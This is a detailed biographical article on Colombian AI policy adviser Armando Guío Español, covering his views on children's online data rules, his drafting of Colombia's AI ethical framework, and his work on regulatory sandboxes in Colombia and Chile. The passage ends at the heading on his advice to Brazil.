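# Armando Guío Español: Colombian technology lawyer and AI policy adviser

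## Legal training and early work on privacy, to 2019

Armando Guío Español is a Colombian lawyer who advises governments on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. He drafted Colombia's ethical framework for AI as a consultant to the Development Bank of Latin America, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020). *Armando Guio-Espanol*, his biographical page on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also lists AI strategies for several Latin American countries and advice to Brazilian authorities. His name also appears as Guio and Guio-Espanol. *The Colombian case*, a paper on Colombia's AI governance by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio, prints it both with and without the accent.

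Guío was a fellow in 2018–2019, and later an affiliate, at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America (formerly the Corporación Andina de Fomento), hired him to advise governments. A CONPES document is a policy paper from Colombia's national council for economic and social policy; it commits ministries to actions but is not a law. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and guidance, sometimes with some rules relaxed. Guío now heads the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers, an association of more than 100 academic centres that study the internet and digital policy.

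### Education and privacy practice

Guío graduated in law, with honours, from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá in 2014. He received a Master of Laws (LL.M.) from Harvard Law School in 2016 and a Master of Public Policy from Oxford in 2018. The OECD page and an older biography at the Berkman Klein Center give these details in nearly identical words, so they probably share a source and do not confirm each other. *Armando Guio Espanol*, the law firm Sterlington's page about him as an associate, adds that he finished in the top 1% at Los Andes and received his LL.M. with honours.

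He gave the fullest account of what he did between Harvard and Oxford in an interview with Kanchinadam, *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Armando Guio-Espanol*, which the centre published in December 2018. Privacy and data protection were already his subjects when he left for Harvard in 2015. After the LL.M. he "worked for a time providing legal advice on privacy matters". He named no employer or client, and the biographies, which give no dates, say only that he has advised public and private entities on data protection.

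That work led to an interest in how AI and robotics would change privacy law around the world. He said he went to Oxford because he wanted to understand the public policy concerns behind the rules as well as the rules themselves.

Accounts differ on when AI became his field. The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Policy Practice on AI Hosts Expert Review of Colombia’s AI Ethical Framework* (2020) dates his work on AI governance to his LL.M. year, 2015–2016. In the center's *Against the Odds* (2025), a notice of one of his essays, he mentions eight years in regional AI policymaking, which would put the start at about 2017. In the 2018 interview, the earliest of the three sources, he brings up AI only when he gets to his years in practice. A gradual move out of privacy law between 2016 and 2018 fits that interview best.

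### The 2018–2019 fellowship

In July 2018 the Berkman Klein Center (2018) announced Guío as one of twenty new fellows, most of whom would spend the academic year in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He joined Youth and Media, a team that studies how people aged roughly 12 to 18 use digital technology. The centre already had an interest in Latin America, and its publications list includes a May 2018 book on young people and digital inclusion there. Guío described Conectados al Sur, a project connected to the Global South, as something he had not seen at other centres.

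Tanvi Kanchinadam, a summer intern on the same team, interviewed Guío. He spoke of the fellowship as still ahead, so the interview records his plans and beliefs before he started.

He asked whether rules that protect young people online also keep them away from technology they will need. He said that many young Latin Americans finish school or even university and find no work, and that 600,000 people in Colombia neither studied nor worked, though he gave no source for the figure. He argued that such people drift easily into illegal groups. Technology could offer them another way to earn a living, or it could close off opportunities, depending partly on whether governments worried about security and privacy let them use it.

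He wanted to gather evidence on this for policymakers, such as data sets on how people in developing countries use technology. "We have lots of stories," he said, but too little to support the theories. Data on use would have helped, but showing that a protective rule reduces digital skills would also require a comparison, for instance between similar teenagers under stricter and looser rules, and Guío did not describe one.

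Guío's plan also included a Latin American counterpart to the Digital Asia Hub, a Hong Kong think tank that the Berkman Klein Center incubated, according to the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio. He admired how the hub brought policymakers, academics and companies together to discuss the regulation of new technology in Asia. The Latin American group would support policymakers and work out which discussions mattered most in the region. Guío saw nationalism as the obstacle. He said Latin American countries shared concerns about access to information, privacy and freedom on the internet but were used to working apart.

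### Age limits and the European example

Guío's main example of protection without evidence was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018. He described it as recommending a minimum age of 16 for services such as Facebook and WhatsApp, and noted that some EU countries had chosen 13, 14 or 15 instead. He concluded from this that nobody had evidence for any of these ages.

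He also thought the limits had a drawback, because teenagers who stay off digital services do not learn to use them. In his view, a developing country with a whole generation in that position could not catch up with richer ones, and already marginalized groups would lose the most. A government might sincerely want to protect them and still end up with a form of "social control", in which one class of people has less access to information than others. He left open the possibility that the limits work, saying "Perhaps we are protecting them!" and adding that he wanted enough evidence to say so.

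The European rule is narrower than his description of it. According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 8 GDPR*, it covers only online services offered directly to children, and only where a company relies on consent as its legal ground for processing personal data. A child of 16 can give that consent alone. Below 16, a parent must give or authorise it, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check. Member states may lower the age by law to as little as 13. The rule sets no minimum age for using a service, so a 14-year-old in a country that keeps the limit at 16 can still join a social network if a parent agrees. Some companies rely on contract instead of consent to process minors' data. *Mind the Gap*, an October 2025 report by the think tank interface, criticises this practice when nobody has checked that the minor can legally enter into a contract.

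A consent rule can still shut children out in practice. Before the GDPR took effect, Eva Lievens, a law professor at Ghent University, wrote in *Wanted* (2016) that providers might stop serving children below the chosen age, and that relying on parents is not always possible or desirable for children. When Croatia consulted on its law, Google came closest to Guío's worry about poorer families, arguing that a parental consent requirement could keep children from less digitally literate homes off online services altogether. Google has a commercial interest in younger users, but the effect it described is plausible.

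Guío was right that countries chose very different ages at which children can consent to data processing. Milkaite and Lievens (2019) tracked each country's choice and the reasons for it in *The GDPR child's age of consent for data processing across the EU*. The positions of the then 28 member states in July 2019 were as follows.

| Age at which a child can consent alone | Number of states | States |
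|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Malta, Portugal, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| 14 | 6 | Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Italy, Lithuania, Spain |
| 15 | 2 | Czech Republic, France |
| 16 | 11 | Croatia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |

Portugal's law still awaited the president's approval. The age was 16 in Greece and Slovenia only because they had not yet passed a national law, and Greece had lowered it to 15 by the time of the Library of Congress survey (2021).

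The reasons governments gave for their choices are better evidence for Guío's point than the spread of ages. Under the GDPR, states could choose, and two governments with the same research could reasonably pick different ages if one cared more about privacy and the other about participation. But many of the reasons they gave had little to do with what children of a given age understand or what happens to them online. The Netherlands kept 16 because its previous law used 16. The United Kingdom noted that 13 matched the minimum age in the terms of Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, and Portugal also cited the platforms' terms. Poland's draft law proposed 13, by analogy with the age at which Polish children can make small everyday contracts, but the final law dropped the provision without explanation, which left the age at 16. The Czech government first proposed 13 and gave its reasons in a note,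 then changed the age to 15 and seems to have published no explanation.

Part of the pattern arose because some countries kept the ages they already used. *Consent to use data on children*, by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reports that before the GDPR a child had to be 14 to give consent in Bulgaria and Spain, and 16 in Hungary and the Netherlands. All four countries still had those ages in 2019.

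Other governments did weigh children's interests. Denmark justified an age of 13 by the educational and social benefits of online services. In Ireland, the children's rights organisations heard by a parliamentary committee all favoured 13, and the government's bill followed their advice. Opposition parties then pushed for 16, citing the profiling and commercial targeting of children and the fact that Germany and the Netherlands had chosen 16, and the final law set that age. The Irish case fits Guío's argument better than the list of ages alone does, because parliament heard expert evidence and then chose a different age. But the politicians also had a reason for wanting 16, and the experts favoured 13 largely because of children's rights to take part and be heard, which is a judgement about values more than a finding about harm.

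Lievens had already complained in 2016 that the drafters of the GDPR had not thoroughly considered children. She called for research from psychology, education, communications and computer science to fill the gap before countries had to choose an age limit. Guío's claim that the age limits lacked a good evidence base is therefore fairly well supported. He also claimed that such limits shut poor young people out and hold back their countries. None of the European material measures these effects, and conditions in Latin America could differ a good deal from those in Europe.

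By October 2025, according to interface, France, Denmark and Greece were among the states calling for mandatory age checks across the EU, or even for bans on social media below a certain age. Such a ban would be much closer to the rule Guío described in 2018 than the GDPR is.

### Profiling, innovation and privacy across regions

Although Guío had doubts about age limits, he wanted legal limits on profiling. In the same interview, he objected to people who call themselves an "open book" and see no reason to care about privacy. He said surveillance was only part of the problem, because banks and governments also sort people into profiles using criteria that can do serious harm. He added that personal biases can enter the algorithms. He did not say what the legal limits should be.

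This position fits his view of age limits, because a rule against profiling restricts what a company does with a child's data but leaves the child free to use the service. Ireland tried a similar rule in 2018, making it an offence for companies to process children's data for direct marketing, profiling or micro-targeting. Such a rule is hard to draft. Within months, the Irish parliament had before it an amending bill that would ban processing for marketing outright only if it was entirely automated, and would presume it illegal if it was partly automated.

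He also complained that companies and governments collected a great deal of data from citizens, while few people told citizens that they could collect and use data themselves. Websites in the United States and Europe likewise gathered data from countries in the Global South, and he asked what those countries received in return.

Guío rejected what he called the "romantic idea" that new technology flourishes where there are no rules. He argued that in many countries innovation grew because proper regulation allowed it to. Companies may cause harm without intending to, he believed, and regulation should correct for that. He thought companies would accept this and wanted good regulation more than deregulation. He gave no country or industry as an example, and a sceptic could reply that successful industries often attract regulation after they have grown. His view helps to explain his later interest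 in regulatory sandboxes, where a regulator helps a firm try out a product.

Kanchinadam also asked him whether privacy was a Western idea, noting that many South Asian languages have no word for it. Guío cited Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, who has challenged the belief that rights come from the West. He said that Europeans, North Americans and Latin Americans have different histories and concerns, but that people everywhere have an interest in protecting their information and having some control over it. He hoped for an eventual international agreement on privacy and digital rights, and thought the discussion should begin within each country. He did not say how much such an agreement could contain if every region kept its own approach. Even the European Union could not agree on one age of consent, though its members share a single regulation and have far closer ties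 than countries worldwide.

### After the fellowship

The centre's 2020 article describes the fellowship year only in general terms. Guío worked closely with Youth and Media and examined how technologies such as AI affect young people. The article doesn't mention a data set of the kind he had hoped to build. It credits his time at the centre with the attention that Colombia's ethical framework later gave to young people. Guío recalled in the article that when he arrived in 2018, countries such as Colombia did not treat AI as a priority and there were "many myths about this technology". He said he learned during the year what AI could actually do and how it might affect the region. In June 2019 the Berkman Klein Center (2019) listed him among the affiliates who would stay on for the following academic year.

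## Colombia's AI strategy and ethical framework, 2019 to 2021

In November 2019, a few months after Guío's fellowship year ended, Colombia adopted a national policy on digital transformation and AI, known as CONPES 3975. It contained four objectives, fourteen lines of action and sixty-two programmes, according to Thoene, García Alonso and Dávila Benavides (2024) in *Ethical Frameworks and Regulatory Governance*. The objectives were to remove barriers to digital technology in companies and public bodies, create conditions for digital innovation, train people in the skills they would need, and prepare the country for the changes AI would bring.

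Most of the policy concerned economic growth. The first of its fourteen principles for AI was to create a national AI market, with Colombia as the laboratory. Others covered evidence for regulation, shared databases, university research and the labour market. The seventh called for an ethical framework that dealt with security and human rights.

The National Planning Department published the policy, and the presidential adviser's office for economic affairs and digital transformation took on much of the AI work. The government relied on four instruments: an international council with six government members and nine outside experts, a six-person task force, the ethical framework, and regulatory sandboxes.

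### Guío's part in the strategy

Guío designed Colombia's first AI strategy, according to his OECD biography. Whether that is accurate depends on which documents count as the strategy. *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America* (Hernández, Canales and de Souza, 2022), a study for the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, treats nine government documents as one package, starting with CONPES 3975. Guío wrote several of the later ones. Muñoz and colleagues credit him with the proposals for the task force and the international council as well as the ethical framework.

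The evidence that Guío designed CONPES 3975 itself is weaker. CAF (2021) dates its technical assistance on the government's AI policy to 2019. Thoene and colleagues report that Guío, whom they call "Guido", directed this assistance, but he was the only person they interviewed. In July 2021, twenty months after the government adopted the policy, he wrote in an article for the OECD that he was still developing the national AI strategy. He is therefore better described as the designer of the documents that put the policy into effect than of the 2019 policy itself.

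He did this work as an outside consultant. Even the report of the government's AI expert mission, *Recomendaciones Mision de Expertos IA colombia* (Gómez Ayerbe, Mujica and colleagues, 2022), lists him as a member of an Inter-American Development Bank expert network, while the other five people on the drafting team have government posts.

Guío's fullest recollections of the period are in the OECD article. He had taught the history of Roman law at a university before he studied abroad, and AI had seemed to him "almost like science fiction". In government he found that each office had its own goals and idea of progress. He introduced the teams to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, an online collection of national AI policies, to give them a shared vocabulary. The Presidency, the ministries and the planning department then began to meet regularly about the initiatives they reported to the OECD.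 He also used the Observatory to persuade the government and CAF that the ethical framework was worth doing. The article appeared on the Observatory's site and is full of praise for it, so its account of what caused these meetings calls for some caution.

Iván Duque was president from 2018 to 2022. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Guío describes working with the president in a 2025 essay for *ReVista*, Harvard's magazine on Latin America. The best documented link between them is a public event in late 2020 at which Duque launched Guío's draft of the ethical framework.

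### The August 2020 draft

*Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Guío Español, 2020) offered principles and tools as a starting point for a national discussion. CAF's directorate for digital innovation in the state commissioned the draft for the presidential adviser's office. María Isabel Mejía supervised the draft and reviewed it along with Víctor Manuel Muñoz and Carlos Santiso. According to a note at the front, it does not represent the official views of the Colombian government or CAF. The review was internal, as a library record for the 2021 paper by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio lists Muñoz's affiliation as the Presidency, which was the client, and he later defended the framework in print with Guío.

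Guío gave two reasons for having a framework. The first was that AI systems in courts, policing and finance had already produced discriminatory results abroad and could conflict with rights in Colombia's 1991 constitution. He also feared that the COVID-19 pandemic would speed up automation at workers' expense. His second reason was that discussing ethics before regulating could produce agreement on the limits of AI while disrupting innovation less than regulation would. People could experiment in the meantime, and the evidence they gathered could justify binding rules later. He expected those rules to rest on the same ethical principles, so he said the ethical discussion had regulatory implications.

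This argument works only if somebody collects the evidence and if the harm done while waiting is tolerable. Guío addressed the first condition by recommending ways to measure the framework's effects, including cases in which AI had harmed citizens' rights. He was less consistent on the second. Following the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, he wrote that governments should suspend facial recognition in sensitive public settings because some of its harms cannot be undone. That would mean acting before the evidence is complete, and he did not include it in his eleven recommendations.

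He divided the life of an AI system into four stages: design, development, implementation, and evaluation of its impact. He chose ten principles, starting from the Berkman Klein Center's January 2020 survey of existing AI principles.

| Principle | What Guío asked for |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Complete information on a system's design, operation and impact, except business secrets |
| Explanation | Information that users and affected people can understand, even about systems whose inner workings experts cannot follow |
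| Privacy | Consent for the use of personal data, and no profiling by criteria that people have not authorised |
| Human control | Full human control of decisions at first, with more autonomy as the technology matures in Colombia |
| Safety | No algorithmic result that endangers a person; only humans may take such decisions |
| Responsibility | Joint liability of designers, developers and users of a system, unless one of them is shown to be responsible |
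| Non-discrimination | Constant checks of errors by sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation |
| Inclusion | A part for historically marginalised groups in design and evaluation |
| Rights of children and adolescents | Use of their data only in their best interests, and algorithms they can understand |
| Social benefit | A clear and identifiable benefit, without which public bodies should not use a system |

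Guío interpreted each principle separately for data, algorithms and the practices of the people involved, a division he took from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. This makes the principles more concrete but also reveals some loose drafting. Although the document has no legal force and cannot make anyone liable, its general principle of responsibility allows one party to be solely liable, while the interpretation for data rules this out.

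### A worked example: Salta

One of Guío's examples of harm was a machine-learning system that the Argentine province of Salta built, with Microsoft's support, to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout. Officials and non-governmental organisations collected data for it on 200,000 people in poor and vulnerable areas. Activists objected that the system invaded privacy and did not address the causes of the problem. Guío, relying on a study by the World Wide Web Foundation, noted that parts of the process were opaque and that nobody could judge whether the results were fair until the government gathered information on the system's impact.

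He did not apply his own principles to the case, but under the transparency principle, for example, Salta would have to disclose where its data came from, how officials classified it and what they would use it for. It would also have to publish the algorithm's prediction criteria, accuracy rate, and numbers of false positives (girls wrongly flagged) and false negatives (girls the model missed). Its practices would have to include naming the teams and their aims, publishing their rules of conduct, and preferring open-source software.

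The error counts matter more than they may seem to. Suppose that a model screens 1,000 girls, of whom 50 later become pregnant, and that it flags 100 girls, including 40 of those 50. It has 60 false positives and 10 false negatives, so 930 of its 1,000 answers are right and its accuracy is 93%. A model that flagged nobody would reach 95% and help no one. Guío therefore wanted two further checks to be compulsory before any system came into use. A confusion matrix is a table of the four kinds of right and wrong answer. The F1 score combines precision (here 40 of 100 flags, or 0.4) with recall (40 of 50 cases, or 0.8):

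F1 = 2 × (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The model that flags nobody scores zero.

Transparency has limits here because the exception for business secrets could allow Microsoft to withhold the model, the part critics would most want to see. Full disclosure also would not settle whether a government should predict pregnancies at all. Guío's principles on privacy and children address that question more directly. Muñoz and colleagues describe the Salta data as personal information used without consent, and the privacy principle would rule out such use in most cases.

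### General and conscious AI

Guío wanted to keep the discussion to existing machine learning, which he described as limited to specific tasks. In his view, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) was not part of current technology, and questions about living with conscious machines belonged more to fiction. He thought debating them was exhausting and drew attention away from data processing and algorithm design, which already affected thousands of people.

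This view dates from 2020 and assumed that AI was confined to narrow tasks, which is no longer true. By late 2026 a single model could write software, solve open problems in mathematics and work for long periods as an agent. Whether any AI system is conscious remains disputed. Guío's point about priorities still holds in part, because a government can harm people with a simple scoring model, but general-purpose systems are now among the present problems he wanted officials to address. He later turned to such systems himself, advising Brazilian authorities on a sandbox for generative AI. That work does not amount to a retraction of what he wrote about general or conscious AI. He had also recommended that the government keep revising the framework as the technology changed.

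### Consultation and the Harvard roundtable

Sources give different dates for the public consultation. *Ethical Framework for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in LATINNO's database of citizen participation, says it ran from the beginning of 2020 to August 2020. The start date cannot be right for this text, because the draft is dated August. Hernández and colleagues give exact dates for three rounds. The first opened on 20 August 2020 and was due to close on 28 August, which probably explains LATINNO's end date, but the Presidency extended it to 15 September. A second version was open for comment from 28 February to 30 March 2021, and the last from 15 May to 11 June 2021.

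The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Policy Practice on AI Hosts Expert Review* places the launch of the consultation shortly before late November 2020, but the first round was already over by then. It probably refers to the next stage, which consisted of discussion meetings. Hernández and colleagues record a series of these meetings between 7 and 15 December, by personal invitation only.

The centre held its own roundtable on 24 November 2020, with more than 25 participants from several countries. Guío presented the draft, and Sandra Cortesi, who directed the Youth and Media team he had worked with as a fellow, moderated the discussion. They concentrated on young people. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Summary Report of Expert Roundtable on Colombia's Draft AI Ethical Framework*, the feedback falls into four areas:

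- keeping the principle on children flexible and suited to different contexts;
- balancing the protection of young people with providing for them and empowering them;
- arranging a dialogue among the groups concerned about how to carry out the framework;
- supplying laws and policies to support it.

The second area relates to Guío's 2018 concern about over-protection. His draft strictly barred the use of children's data except in their best interests, but it also asked for children to help design and evaluate systems meant for them. The fourth area was similar to critics' later complaint about enforcement. The participants were Guío's colleagues, so the roundtable was expert advice more than an independent review.

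Hernández and colleagues were much harsher about the consultation as a whole. Their Colombian informants complained that the first draft was an unsearchable image file, that people without internet access could not take part, and that the deadlines were too short, with about 18 working days in the first round. They also said that the drafters favored international bodies over local experts and stayed away from forums held by Colombian academics and civil society. The government did advertise the process in newspapers and on social media, and it published the first two versions in both English and Spanish.

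Muñoz and colleagues give a more favourable account, in which companies, universities, students, NGOs and international organisations joined discussion tables whose conclusions went into the text. Both accounts can be true, since a government can invite a wide range of people and still decide who comes. A column on infojustice goes further, claiming that the Duque government collected no local opinions, but the three comment rounds contradict this. The better-founded complaint is that the public could comment only on finished drafts.

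### The final version

The government launched the final text on 12 October 2021. Guío, working as a consultant, had written the first version alone as a discussion paper. Elena Tamayo Uribe, a contractor at the Presidency, and Pablo Gómez Ayerbe, from the presidential adviser's office, joined him for the second, and María Paula Mujica, another contractor, for the third. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights group, cites the Presidency's administrative department as the publisher.

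The final version was also narrower in scope, because it was a guide for public agencies, while Guío's draft was for both public bodies and companies. Muñoz and colleagues expected the public sector to lend ethical guides credibility so that companies would adopt them later, and they suggested testing a version for the private sector. The ten principles became nine because transparency and explanation were merged. A comparison with the list in Hernández and colleagues shows that the fifteen tools changed more.

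| Tool in the August 2020 draft | Place in the final version |
|---|---|
| Algorithm assessment | Kept as a tool |
| Algorithm auditing | Not listed |
| Data cleaning | Kept as a tool |
| Smart explanation (explaining only where the benefits exceed the costs) | Kept as a tool |
| Evaluation of legitimacy | Kept as a tool |
| Design of sustainable and reliable systems | Became a recommendation |
| Definition and management of risks | Kept as a tool |
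| Differential privacy (statistics that reveal nothing about any one person) | Not listed |
| Internal codes of conduct | Kept as a tool |
| Education and research in AI ethics | Became a recommendation |
| Privacy impact assessment | Kept as a tool |
| Ethical "litmus test" for new uses of data | Not listed |
| Personal data stores and portability | Not listed |
| Business ethics and human-rights programmes | Became a recommendation |
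| Governance models | Kept as a tool |

The loss of auditing is the most important of these changes, because audits were the only tool on the list designed to let outsiders test a system's behaviour. The main addition of 2021 was a public dashboard where agencies report how they apply the principles, and Thoene and colleagues found that its indicators for human control and safety still included audits. The dashboard also covered gender equality and environmental impact, which were not among the nine principles. Agencies could show social benefit by linking a project to one of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which most public projects could do.

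### Enforcement

Agencies faced no penalty for ignoring the framework. Muñoz and colleagues, who include two of the framework's four authors, defend this choice. They argue that guidance is easier to adopt and update than binding rules, and that agencies are more willing to use AI when they do not fear sanctions. Pressure on agencies would come from publicity instead. In what Muñoz and colleagues call the Ethical Algorithm Register, modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki and apparently the same tool as the dashboard, each agency describes its project, the ethical risks and its steps to address them, and gives a contact for questions. Agencies would then compete for a good reputation, and citizens could ask them to justify themselves.

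This works only if agencies report honestly and someone reads the reports. An agency with a harmful system has the most reason to omit it or describe it favorably, and without an audit the public would struggle to find out. Muñoz and colleagues concede much of this. They cite research that found no evidence that a code of ethics changes software developers' decisions, warn of "ethics washing", and admit that some of Colombia's principles come with no method for acting on them. They end by urging the government to take "sturdier action" in regulating AI.

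Thoene and colleagues place Colombia among market-oriented states that promote self-regulation. They criticize the national strategy for not naming the responsible actors or any means of monitoring, and ask who would regularly check AI systems against the principles. *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* (2023), an article in a Colombian law journal, argues for a mandatory framework. In 2020, Guío hoped that the principles would not need to be binding at first, but he recommended that the government constantly review whether a legal instrument was needed. His ethics-first argument is therefore compatible with a later law, but it requires the government to measure the results. According to the infojustice column, the Duque government never evaluated the impact of its AI policies.

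### Use by public bodies

The framework had some use. Muñoz and colleagues describe the register as a working tool. In December 2023 the Secretaría Distrital de Salud (2023), Bogotá's health department, recommended the final text and highlighted its advice on ethics education and monitoring AI systems, though a recommendation is weak evidence of practice. Muñoz and colleagues also cite two public projects with social benefits: a soil-analysis service for farmers, run by the agricultural research body Agrosavia, and a system that the national adoption agency uses when it interviews families. They present both as opportunities to apply the principles more deeply, which suggests that the agencies had not yet applied them much. Neither they nor Thoene and colleagues describe a system that an agency changed or withdrew because of the framework.

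In his OECD article, Guío wrote that the framework gave regulators solid ground for deciding whether a technology met ethical standards, and that Colombia's example had led Peru, Chile and Brazil to put ethics first in their own strategies. Influence on Peru and Chile is plausible, as he worked with both governments. Brazil is a poor example because the consultation on its strategy already covered the ethical use of AI. Hernández and colleagues date that consultation to between December 2019 and March 2020, months before his draft existed. Colombia and Brazil both drew on the OECD's AI principles of May 2019.

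Colombia wrote a new AI policy in 2025, building on CONPES 3975 but acknowledging continuing problems with governance, according to Digital Watch's *Colombia's national AI policy*.

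## Regulatory sandboxes in Latin America, 2020 to 2024

Guío wanted Colombia to gather evidence about AI before writing binding rules, and a regulatory sandbox is one way to do that. In 2020 he wrote a conceptual model of AI sandboxes for the Colombian government, followed by a proposal for Chile in 2021. He later advised Brazilian authorities and wrote a comparative study for the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC).

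### How a sandbox runs

The term comes from computing, where programmers run suspect code in an isolated "sandbox" so that it cannot damage the rest of a network. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator published one of the first definitions of a regulatory version. In the ECLAC study, *Entornos regulatorios de prueba en economías en desarrollo* (Guio, 2025), Guío describes how the sandbox of Malaysia's central bank has worked since 2016:

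1. A firm applies. It must show that its product is new and useful, that it conflicts with a rule the bank administers, and that it is ready for a test. The bank replies within 15 working days.
2. The firm and the bank agree on the limits of the test, the safeguards, and the measures of success or failure.
3. The firm offers the product to real customers for up to 12 months, with exemptions from the rules in question, and reports regularly to the bank.
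4. If the test succeeds, the firm prepares to expand. If it fails, the firm withdraws the product with as little harm to customers as possible.

By the end of a sandbox, the regulator should know whether the rule still makes sense. Malaysia's central bank reviewed a range of digital identity apps and used the sandbox only for those that raised doubts about who the customer was.

Guío defines a regulatory sandbox as a platform on which a regulator loosens particular rules for a time, partly to find out whether they need changing. Many sandboxes relax no rules, and he thinks these miss the point. Suppose a law requires people to open bank accounts in person. A regulator could let one firm open accounts by video for a year and then compare its fraud rate with that of ordinary branches. If the regulator only advised the firm on how to obey the law, the firm might save on legal fees, but no one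 would learn whether the law is necessary.

A regulator cannot use a lower-ranking rule to suspend a statute, as Guío (2021) explains in *Sandbox Regulatorio de Inteligencia Artificial en Chile*. Colombia's financial regulator can run real tests because Decree 1234 of 2020 allows it to set a special framework for each one. An authority without such a power can still try out a new reading of a vague rule, or change technical requirements that the law leaves to it. Data-protection authorities often have little room for this. In *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa*, a report for Derechos Digitales, Camacho Gutiérrez (2025) cites the French authority, which says it runs a "sandbox" but not a "regulatory sandbox", because the law on personal data does not let it lift any restrictions.

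### The argument for smart regulation

In May 2021 Muñoz and colleagues made the general case for sandboxes in the journal *Global Policy*. They argued that four features of AI defeat traditional regulation:

- Autonomy: a system acts by itself, so it is hard to prove who caused a harm and to hold them liable afterwards.
- Opaqueness: outsiders do not understand how a system works, so regulators do not know what to write rules about.
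- Diffuseness: development teams are spread over several countries, and most are beyond a developing country's reach.
- Constant change: AI develops faster than any other sector, and nobody knows in which direction.

In developing countries, copying a law like the GDPR would also burden small local firms, while a country that wrote its own rules might drive away large technology companies, which would lose little by leaving a small market.

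The paper acknowledged that self-regulation has some advantages, since companies understand their products and can change their rules quickly. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, for example, had refused to sell facial recognition to the police. But it argued that companies have little reason to put safety before sales, and that governments that rely on them never learn how the technology works. Most of these companies are also based in rich countries and write their rules with the public there in mind.

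As an alternative, the paper proposes smart regulation, in which government, companies and third parties share the work and use flexible tools, with sandboxes as the main example. It also recommends "regulatory beaches", which admit more firms for longer, and policy prototyping, in which companies act as if a draft law were already in force. The paper expresses hope that Colombia will help develop a voluntary AI standard for Latin America.

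The four features create difficulties, but they do not rule out ordinary law. Guío's draft of the ethical framework proposed joint liability, which is one answer to the first. A country can also regulate how a system is used within its borders, wherever the developers live. The paper concludes only that sandboxes and beaches help with opaqueness and constant change. The sandboxes it describes also do not suit the dangers it stresses most, disinformation and inequality. Sandboxes supervise those who apply, and someone who spreads fake news from abroad will not apply to a Colombian regulator.

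Muñoz and his two co-authors were also judging their own work. Muñoz had led the national policy that the paper praises and by then headed the administrative department of the presidency, and both co-authors had worked on the ethical framework. They had few results to judge, because the financial sandbox was eight months old, the privacy sandbox had not opened, and the beaches did not exist.

### Colombia's privacy sandbox

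The privacy sandbox belonged to the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), Colombia's authority for data protection, competition and consumer protection. The SIC published a draft on 4 November 2020, received 77 comments in 17 submissions, and answered them in February 2021. It set out the final design in *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in Artificial Intelligence projects* (April 2021).

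Companies and public bodies from Colombia or abroad could apply. A project had to use AI and personal data in online commerce, advertising or marketing, and still be at the design stage, before it processed any data. The application form included questions about what data the project would use and whether any of it came from minors. From July 2021, the SIC would advise the chosen projects for at least a year under a written agreement and send them reports with recommendations.

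The advice was not binding, and the sandbox did not relax any data-protection rules for participants. Their one legal incentive was that the sandbox would help them put data-protection measures in place. A Colombian decree requires the SIC to take such measures into account when it considers penalizing a company, whether or not that company joined the sandbox.

Guío's documented role was in design. In his 2020 conceptual model, he argued that a single authority has too narrow a view of a technology that affects many sectors. The SIC quotes the model and, for this reason, planned to invite other bodies as participants or observers. Guío also proposed a group to coordinate the country's sandboxes, and Colombia later set up a national commission for that purpose. CAF, for which he wrote the model, did the initial design work on the privacy sandbox. The SIC kept sole responsibility for running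 it, and neither its document nor the ECLAC study describes Guío as choosing or supervising projects.

Guío himself judged the project's impact limited because privacy by design was not an urgent question for Colombian regulators, or at least nobody had tied it to a planned reform. The SIC had planned one call for applicants but held a second to attract more, and he found the later projects more interesting. The first participants needed two years to produce initial results. Lawyers ran the project, so the discussions were more about legal rules than technology. He credits it with international recognition and some regional influence, but in discussing its results he gives no number of participants and names no product or change in the law that came out of it.

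His most damaging finding is that the SIC opened Colombia's first AI sandbox without any system for collecting information, so it left no usable record and only participants learned from it. This weakens his 2020 case for experimenting before legislating.

The financial regulator did better. Four or five people run its sandbox, *laArenera*, alongside other work, and firms can test products there for up to two years. The first project let banks handle deposits and withdrawals for cryptocurrency exchanges. According to Guío, the regulator later promoted new legislation on open banking and financial inclusion.

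### The proposal for Chile

CAF commissioned Guío's paper on Chile for the country's under-secretariat for the economy, and it appeared in August 2021. Chile's draft AI policy already included a commitment to explore sandboxes. Guío used three approaches to new technology the OECD had identified: wait and see, test and learn, or prohibit. He thought Chile could wait before passing an AI-specific law. But its consumer, competition, finance and health laws already applied to AI systems, so he thought it should start testing those laws.

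Guío expected a sandbox to make Chile more competitive, attract investment, bring scientists and officials together, and help the country agree on rules. His evidence was strongest on investment but still weak. He cited two South Korean researchers, Goo and Heo, who reported that 30% of the firms that completed the British sandbox received venture capital and that the average investment rose 6.6 times. But regulators pick innovative firms, and investors might have backed many of them anyway. He also cited JP Morgan's decision to open a commercial bank in Colombia, although the bank's officials mentioned both the sandbox and new rules on cloud data storage.

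The later ECLAC study is more balanced. Guío cites research by Cornelli and colleagues, who found that British firms raised 15% more capital after they entered the sandbox. He also cites a study that found higher compliance costs and could not establish that the sandbox had helped digital banks grow. This evidence all comes from finance, mostly in rich countries, and gives little indication of what an AI sandbox would do for Chile.

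The paper ends with eight steps, from working groups to the selection of participants. Guío left it to the Chileans to decide which authority would lead the sandbox and which rules it would test. Chile was still consulting the public more than two years later, according to Camacho Gutiérrez, whose data run to December 2023.

### Advice to Brazil

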